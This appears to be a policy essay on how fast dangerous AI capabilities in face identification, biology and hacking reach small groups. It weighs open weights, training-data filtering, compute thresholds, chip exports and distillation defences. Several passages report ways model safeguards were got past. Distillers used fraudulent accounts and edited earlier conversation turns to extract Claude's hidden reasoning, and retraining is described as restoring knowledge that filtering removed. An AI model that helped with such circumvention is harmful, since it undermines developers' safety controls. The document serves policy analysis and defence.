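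These specialised models are cheap to train compared with leading language models. *OpenProteinSet* (2023) released a large public collection of training data and used it to repeat AlphaFold 2's training on 44 graphics processors. At $2 an hour each, the processors would cost about $2,100 a day, or $63,000 a month, which is about 1/900 of the $58 million estimated earlier for the language model Kimi K2.5. The retrained AlphaFold 2 reached as much as 90% of its final accuracy in under 3% of the training time, so a group willing to accept a worse model could spend much less.

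Part of AlphaFold's training uses an earlier version's predictions as extra examples. The researchers took these predictions from the original AlphaFold 2 because making their own would have cost too much. A newcomer without access to a released model would therefore have had to spend more.

Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, in May 2024. According to the references in *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026), the company set terms for using the model's parameters that November, and two free alternatives, Chai-1 and Boltz-1, appeared before the end of the year. The Chinese company ByteDance released another, Protenix, in January 2025, eight months after AlphaFold 3 was announced.

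Whether these models matched AlphaFold 3 depends on how strict the comparison is. According to *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026), ByteDance described the version it released in February 2026 as the first open model to beat AlphaFold 3 across varied tests with the same data cutoff, model size and computing per prediction. Open groups took under eight months to build a comparable model and perhaps 21 months to build a better one. ByteDance allows commercial use of the February version and offers protein design tools alongside it.

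However, to cause harm with a design, a group also needs a laboratory, suitable materials and people who can do delicate work reliably. Language models are starting to supply some of the knowledge this work requires. In an experiment described in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, people without a scientific background wrote instructions for a laboratory procedure. Those with access to leading models had 4.7 times the odds (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing workable instructions, compared with those who had only the internet.

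The success rate implied by odds 4.7 times as high depends on how many of the internet group succeeded. If 10% had succeeded, the rate would be 34%, and if half had, it would be 82%. Either would be a substantial improvement, but the experiment measured written plans. The institute checked a selection of AI-written instructions in a real laboratory, which shows that such instructions can work but not that a beginner could carry them out.

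In the same institute's tests, models were up to 90% better than human experts at suggesting why an experiment had gone wrong. Such a model can partly replace an experienced colleague for a novice, who would still lack manual skill, equipment and materials. The models could find the parts of a genetic design in online databases but struggled to complete a design from start to finish. These results cover models released up to October 2025, and newer ones have probably improved.

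The lag of eight to 21 months is therefore a minimum for biology. If a group overcame the physical obstacles, its victims would have little protection. Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may greatly favour attackers, so defenders could struggle even with better models.

### Hacking when defenders have the better model

Hacking is the clearest case in which a head start can prevent harm. Software companies can use the time to repair flaws before attackers discover them, whereas people can't change their faces before a search engine finds them. Records of past flaws are public, but the leading AI companies keep many of their training methods secret. Attackers therefore depend mainly on released models, which trail the leading companies' models by four to seven months.

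Suppose attackers can download a comparable model *L* months after its closed rival appears. A flaw is closed in time if

*a* + *f* + *r* < *L*,

where *a* is the time before defenders get access, *f* the time they need to find and fix the flaw, and *r* the time until users install the repair. With *L* at 4.5 months, a company that gets access after two weeks, fixes the flaw in a month and reaches its users in two more has a month to spare. A hospital that updates its computers twice a year may still be exposed, because *r* alone can be six months.

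The formula is too optimistic in two ways. Attackers can learn where a flaw was from the published repair, as Lee's experiment with browser updates demonstrated, so they may not need a model good enough to find it. They may also get past the safeguards of a leading closed model, and then they do not have to wait for a downloadable one. The UK AI Security Institute found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested. But for some kinds of request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past the safeguards of one model as those of another released six months earlier.

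The defenders' lead in ability is also modest. The institute found that the length of hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert, doubled at least every eight months. At that rate, a lead of four to seven months means the defenders' models can complete tasks about 1.4 to 1.8 times as long. That difference can determine whether a model finds a flaw or misses it. Large software companies can use the lead well because one repair protects millions of customers, but a small business with nobody to install updates gains far less.

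### Objections to reasoning from faces

Face identification, fake imagery and cloned voices are biased examples, since people study their spread because they did spread. A fairer test would list many dangerous capabilities when frontier actors first showed them, then count how many reached small groups. Without such a count, the time lags in these cases indicate how quickly a capability spreads when it does, but not how likely it is to spread.

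Nuclear weapons never reached small groups. *Democratizing Harm* (Kreps, 2021) explains that building them takes a great deal of money, natural resources and scientific expertise, and the states that control the technology have strong reasons to keep it from others. Fighter aircraft have also remained with advanced militaries. By contrast, people can copy a face model at almost no cost, and thousands of companies and researchers have harmless uses for one.

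Needing physical equipment does not always stop a capability from spreading, though. Kreps cites a count of 440 armed drone attacks by non-state groups, 99% of them between August 2016 and March 2020. Such groups could buy cheap civilian drones. Whether ordinary customers buy the equipment may matter more than whether the capability requires any. That is a reason not to rely too heavily on the need for a laboratory as a barrier, since many harmless businesses and schools have one, although skill and dangerous materials are harder to buy.

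The performance ceiling is another reason for caution. Small firms caught up in naming someone from a clear photograph because the leaders had little left to improve. For a capability without such a ceiling, a small group may match what the leaders could do a year earlier while the leaders keep improving. How reassuring that is depends on how much harm the group could do with the older capability.

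### Estimating when a small group will gain a capability

These cases suggest a way to make a rough forecast:

1. Define the task, the required success rate, and the group's budget and skill.
2. Estimate when a good enough model will become available to download, and how likely that is.
3. Estimate when the group could afford to train one itself.
4. Take the earlier date, then add the time needed for whatever the model does not supply, such as a usable program, a gallery or a laboratory.

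The wait in step 3 comes from rearranging the earlier formula for falling training costs. If training first costs *C* dollars and the group has *B*, it is

*t* = log₂(*C*/*B*) / (1/*h* + 1/*g*) years,

where *h* and *g* are the times in which better hardware and better algorithms each halve the cost. For language models, Kembery cites an estimate of 8.4 months for *g*.

For example, a closed language model that cost $50 million to train might have a new hacking skill, while a few programmers have $10,000.

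| Input | Value in the example | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Training cost | $50 million | Outsiders' estimates can be wrong by several times, and a fourfold error moves the date by about a year |
| Group's budget | $10,000 | Ten times as much money brings the date forward by about 1.7 years |
| Hardware | Halves the cost every 2 years | The trend covers 2006 to 2021 and may not continue |
| Algorithms | Halve the cost every 8.4 months | The 95% interval is 5.3 to 13 months, and small developers may gain much less |
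| Lag of downloadable models | 2 to 10 months | Depends on the test and on how large a jump the new model made |
| Chance that someone releases one | 80% | A guess, and anything from 50% to 95% is defensible |
| Turning the model into a working tool | 1 month to 2 years | Comes from a few cases, all of them successes |
| Gallery, laboratory or materials | None | Could outweigh everything else in biology |

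If a company releases a comparable model, the group gains the skill between three months and just under three years after the closed model's launch. The low figure is the shortest release lag plus the shortest time to make a tool, and the high figure is the longest lag plus the longest time.

If nobody releases one, the formula gives 6.4 years, or 4.4 to 8.6 years across the interval for algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues suggest much slower progress for the smallest models, a 20-fold saving in ten years, and at that rate the formula gives about 13 years. Adding the time to build a tool makes the full range roughly 4.5 to 15 years.

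The forecast should keep these two ranges separate, with an 80% chance of the first and 20% of the second. Averaging their midpoints with those weights gives about 3.2 years, which is too late for the first range and too early for the second. The 80% should be revised regularly because it would fall sharply if the main Chinese developers stopped releasing their models. Once someone releases a comparable model, the only remaining uncertainty is how long it takes to build a tool.

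## Ways to slow the spread or prepare for it

How soon a small group gains a new hacking skill depends mostly on whether some company gives away a good enough model. Governments and developers can try to prevent such releases. They can also limit what models learn, who gets the chips to train them and how easily rivals can copy their answers. These controls are more likely to delay the spread of a capability than to stop it, so how people use the extra time matters.

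### Keeping the weights private

AISI notes that a developer that keeps its model's weights private can still watch for misuse after launch, ban users, repair a safeguard when someone gets around it, or withdraw the model. It loses these options permanently once it publishes the weights. A download site can delete its copy, but anyone who already has the file can pass it on. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral released through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

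Developers can also choose an option between a closed model and a public one, such as a staged release, in which they first give the weights to vetted researchers and widen access only if few problems appear. Pilz and colleagues recommend this kind of restricted access for advanced models but warn that competitors, governments or terrorist groups may try to steal the weights. If even one stolen copy reaches the internet, the effect is the same as a public release.

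Some control is still possible after release because the best open-weight models are so large. NTIA notes that large models usually run in commercial data centres, where a legal order can reach them more easily. Pilz and colleagues suggest that cloud companies check who their customers are and shut down models that are causing harm. They cite Amazon's decision to stop hosting the social network Parler after the attack on the US Capitol as a precedent for refusing a customer. These measures would work on most people who want to run GLM-5.3 today, because they have to rent a server. They would stop working once a comparable model fits on a gaming computer, possibly as early as 2027.

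Withholding weights also has drawbacks. A hospital or bank can run an open-weight model without sending its records to another company, and the developer can't change or retire its copy. AISI uses open weights for some of its safety research.

The face identification case suggests that withholding a capability works only while few others can build it. Far fewer organisations can afford to train a leading language model than a face model, so each company's decision has more effect on whether the capability spreads. But if nine of ten such companies keep their weights private and the tenth publishes its own, small groups still get a model.

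### Filtering what a model learns

Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the published model contains less information that could help an attacker. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with knowledge related to biological weapons. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text.

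The filter worked in two steps. A simple program searched every document for specialist terms and kept the roughly 92% that contained fewer than two. A small language model then classified each remaining document as one to keep or discard. Together the two steps used less than 1% as much computing as the training. The filtering took a day and a half on 80 processors, which would cost about $5,800 at $2 an hour each. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second step and discarded everything the first one flagged. They saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

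The researchers then tried to restore the removed knowledge by training the filtered models for about 10,000 more steps, on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within several hundred steps, but the filtered models resisted the attack for all 10,000. It took 17 hours on two processors, or about $70 at the same price, so a determined group could afford a much longer attack.

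These results may not carry over to leading models, since GLM-5.3 has at least 46 times as many parameters. The tests also measured factual knowledge rather than the ability to carry out laboratory work. Always picking the longest answer would have scored 46% on the original multiple-choice questions, so the team also used versions that were harder to guess.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer to each question, the models did well. A second safeguard, called circuit breaking, reduced this problem by training the model to scramble its own processing of harmful topics. But no model withstood an attacker who both retrained it and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the text could read it themselves. That is a fair point about a single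 fact, but it is less convincing for a beginner who needs a long technical paper explained.

Filtering the training data would not have helped with face identification, because the photographs that train a network to unlock a phone also train it to identify strangers. Hacking is probably closer to face identification than to biology in this respect, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same knowledge as repairing one.

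A filter also doesn't protect anyone from a developer who chooses not to use it. Biological data could therefore be put under tiered access, in which most of it stays public and only vetted researchers can use the small part most likely to help someone cause harm. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a version for closed models, in which the developer trains the model without the dangerous knowledge, then lets it consult a restricted database for trusted users. Tiered access would work best for unpublished data, since researchers kept using Microsoft's face collection after the company withdrew it, but most of the data for training biological models is already public.

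### Compute thresholds and chip exports

Regulators favour controlling compute because large data centres are expensive, easy to notice and owned by few companies. Kembery adds that the amount of compute gives some warning of what a model will be able to do before its training is finished. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The European Union's AI Act, as passed in 2024, presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

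A training run of 10²⁵ operations, the European threshold, costs about $100 million at 10¹⁷ operations per dollar. A good face model costs about $1,500 to train, nearly 70,000 times less, so no threshold of this kind would have covered one. Even Kimi K2.5, which scored almost as well as GPT-5, falls below the European threshold if Epoch AI's estimate of 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations is right.

Better algorithms keep moving capabilities below a fixed threshold. If a capability first takes *C* operations, the threshold is *T* and the computing needed halves every *g* months, a developer can reach the capability without crossing the threshold after

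*t* = *g* log₂(*C*/*T*) months.

With *C* at 5 × 10²⁵, *T* at 10²⁵ and *g* at 8.4 months, that takes about 20 months, or 12 to 30 months across the 95% confidence interval for *g*. Kembery calculates that by 2029 someone could train a model as good as the best of 2024 for the price of a family car, and one like Microsoft's small Phi-3 for about $83. Governments could lower the threshold every year, but they would then have to supervise more and more developers whose models are harmless.

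Chip export controls don't reach small groups directly either. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner writes that the controls are useless for stopping someone from putting eight processors in a basement. They can more realistically limit how many organisations build the enormous clusters needed for leading models. This could still slow the spread to small groups, which depend on those organisations for free models.

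Until November 2026, Chinese companies could get around the controls by renting American chips in other countries. The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), announced a rule to close this route. From 19 November, advanced chips need a licence if they are going to a data centre that provides significant computing to companies with headquarters or parents in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Sending such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand now also requires a licence, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

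Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the best closed models at its release. Because this lag grows between releases, it would average about 155 days with a release every six months and about 246 days with one a year. These estimates assume that the lag at release stays the same and that no other developer narrows the lag between Moonshot's releases.

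The shortage may also push companies to use their chips more efficiently. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says matches models three to four times as large. Export rules do not affect models that people have already downloaded.

### Blocking distillation

Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, became a political issue in 2026. In February OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models, Defense One (2026) reported. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax made more than 13 million of these exchanges and DeepSeek about 150,000. Resellers spread the requests over many accounts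 and replaced any that Anthropic closed. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

These accusations are much more specific than the earlier suspicions about GLM-5.2, although they come from a competitor. They show that the Chinese companies valued Claude's answers, but not how much those answers improved their models. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, an article in favour of sanctions, acknowledges that the public record does not show how heavily any particular laboratory relies on distillation.

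The US government's response in April consisted mostly of plans. PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026) reports that on 23 April Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused foreign organisations "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation. Kratsios promised to share information with American companies and consider penalties. A day earlier, a House committee had approved a bill that would require the government to publish a list of distillers and allow it to freeze their assets. Companies were reluctant to warn one another about fraudulent accounts because they were unsure how much information competition law allowed them to share.

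*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US government had not used its trade blacklist to punish distillation. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, suggested that AI companies' own defences might reduce the need for government action.

Those defences mainly protect the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Anthropic tested how much this reasoning helps a distiller, according to 许 (Xu) in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* ("Anthropic reports progress against distillation"). A model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4% of the problems in a standard programming test, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning solved 71.8%, which means it failed about 44% more often.

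Anthropic stopped new developer accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which distillers had been doing to make Claude reveal its reasoning. It also built a detector that blocks attempts to extract the reasoning, and began charging for the blocked requests. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that the new methods cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. OpenAI reported a similar improvement in November. In its own tests, attacks that had extracted protected reasoning from GPT-6 Astra 54.0% of the time succeeded 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra (O'Shei, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, 2026).

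Even a large reduction may leave a distiller with enough data. A cut of 90 to 99% in the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted in February would leave between 160,000 and 1.6 million, at least as many as DeepSeek had collected. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that researchers usually test a defence right after distillation, but a real developer would go on to train the copy by trial and error. They found that, with this further training, data that any customer could easily obtain improved a model's reasoning as much as the full hidden reasoning did. OpenAI, however, found that full reasoning kept its advantage over summaries after a light round of such training. How well hiding the reasoning works may therefore depend on how much further training a distiller can do.

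The best sign that the defences work is the delay of Z.ai's GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters that was planned for release in November. One unnamed person told The Business Times that better protection against distillation was part of the reason for the delay, and that the new chip rule could push the release into 2027. This evidence is thin, but it is consistent with Anthropic's claim that Z.ai had copied American models' hacking abilities.

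Some of this protection disadvantages honest customers. O'Shei objects that people who use AI agents need to see an agent's reasoning, because it often shows the first sign that the agent is going wrong. Anthropic also turned away paying customers who wanted trillions of tokens. It has asked other companies to adopt similar defences so that distillers do not move to a less protected model.

Facebook and Venmo did little more than send letters when Clearview copied their users' photographs. AI companies have tried much harder to stop distillation, perhaps because it copies their own product rather than their users' photographs.

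### Using the delay

Toner calls the time before a dangerous capability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". It starts when people can clearly forecast that the capability is coming, so better forecasts lengthen the buffer as much as later releases do. She suggests using this time to help power and water companies improve their computer security, and to build the best models' skills into defensive software before attackers have them. For biology, her examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. She is not an expert in either field and offers these only as illustrations.

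*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controls on who develops AI become harder to enforce as the number of developers grows, and that they block good uses along with bad ones. The paper therefore urges governments to also reduce the harm that a capability does once it has spread.

Pilz and colleagues want the leading developers to act first, by testing for dangerous capabilities and warning governments, since these companies usually discover such capabilities before anyone else. They suggest that governments require these tests and warnings, and pay for defences that companies would not build on their own. Some defences also create risks. An AI system that protects a power company needs access to its most sensitive networks, and one that protects people from manipulation might have to read their private messages.

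The spread of hacking ability in 2026 tested these ideas in practice. Selected defenders had Mythos Preview for less than five months before Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which came close to matching it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to improve basic security and use AI for defence.

The defenders found many flaws that attackers might otherwise have found first, but it is unclear how many the software's owners fixed, or how many users installed the fixes. A buffer can also end without a new release. Toner warns that someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

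There was far longer to prepare for face identification, but hardly anyone used the time. Nearly five years passed between Eric Schmidt's warning in 2011 and the launch of FindFace, yet social networks still left profile pictures easy to copy. The EU's ban on scraping faces took effect almost 14 years after the warning.

One reason may be that Schmidt's warning gave people little to act on. He did not publish a false alarm rate, let outsiders test the system or say when others might catch up. AISI and CAISI now publish such measurements for hacking, which makes a warning easier to check. Somebody still has to pay for the defences.

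### Can nonproliferation last?

Schmidt now supports much stricter controls. With Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, he has proposed nonproliferation, in which governments would keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Toner summarises their plan as tracking advanced chips, locking down the weights of models that people could misuse, and building safeguards into AI systems.

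The case for this is strongest when a single attack could be catastrophic and defence is difficult. If a released model helped someone start an epidemic, repairing its safeguards afterwards would not help the victims. Pilz and colleagues also think governments may have to restrict a capability that greatly favours attackers, and they give biotechnology as the most worrying example.

Toner accepts that terrorists would try to use such models and that one attack could kill thousands or even millions of people. She objects that the cost of any fixed capability keeps falling. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking until the traces in ordinary soil were enough. Inspectors would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, and they would still miss some bombs. She expects AI controls to become more intrusive and less effective in the same way,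 because a task that needs a world-class computing cluster often runs on a gaming chip a couple of years later.

Even nuclear weapons have been hard to contain. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* lists the efforts involved, including a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and military confrontation. Those efforts were easier because a bomb requires enriched uranium. Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that nuclear-style inspection is no longer enough for AI, because nobody can detect what people do with a model on their own computers.

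The two sides agree more about the next few years than about the long term. Toner is open to each of the three measures and supports keeping the most advanced models private for months or years, while the nonproliferation plan is meant to indefinitely prevent the capability from spreading. Toner admits that buffers may be too short to avert a disaster if AI advances very quickly.

Much of the dispute depends on what defenders can do with extra time. A few months are useful to software companies, but new vaccines and monitoring systems in biology may take years. This is a reason to accept more burdensome controls in biology while the laboratory work is still hard.

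The spread of face identification is hard to slow and hard to prepare for. Good models were so cheap to train that controls on chips or weights would not have worked, and people can't adapt by changing their faces.

### Rules in the United States and Europe

In July 2024, NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open-weight models or to rule out future restrictions. It stressed that these models let people with little money take part in AI research and keep a few large companies from controlling the market. It recommended that the government collect evidence, measure how far open models trail closed ones, and be ready to act if the risks grew. NTIA acknowledged that the evidence might arrive only after a developer had released a dangerous model.

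The US government has since measured open-weight models more than it has restricted them. CAISI now tests models such as GLM-5.2 and estimates how far they lag behind frontier models. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and his administration's AI plan that July encouraged open-weight models.

Zhou reports that the United States had not banned Chinese open-weight models by October 2026. Congress was considering narrower measures. A bill introduced on 1 October would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them. The Senate's defence budget bill would apply a similar rule to the Defense Department, covering ten Chinese developers and any model substantially derived from theirs. These bills might persuade American companies to choose other models, but a criminal could still download the Chinese ones. Nvidia has invested about $800 million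 in Reflection AI, an American company that released its first open-weight model in October.

The European Commission has broader powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). The AI Act covers any company that supplies a model in the EU, even if the company is based elsewhere, so the Commission can act against Moonshot or Z.ai. As passed, the Act exempts open models from some of its paperwork unless they pose a systemic risk. The Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it was trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations.

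Enforcement against a foreign developer would be harder. Three percent of Z.ai's 2025 revenue is about $3 million, so the maximum fine would be €15 million. A company that wants European customers might pay that, but Clearview ignored larger fines. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the market. That could stop European companies from offering GLM-5.3 as a service, but people who had already downloaded the model would still have it.

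Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed new American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The law would require leading laboratories to assess their models' risks and admit outside evaluators, and would let the government block dangerous training runs. A laboratory that built a much stronger model would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would let the leading companies shape the rules in their own favour.

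An American law of this kind would not bind Moonshot or Z.ai, and it could even shorten the time defenders have. If each new American model arrived 60 to 90 days later while Chinese developers kept their present pace, a single wait would cut a lag of four to five months by 40% to 75%. The lag would shrink less if the Chinese companies depend on American models to make progress, because the wait would delay them too. Defenders could also use the wait to prepare, if the laboratory tells them what its new model can do.
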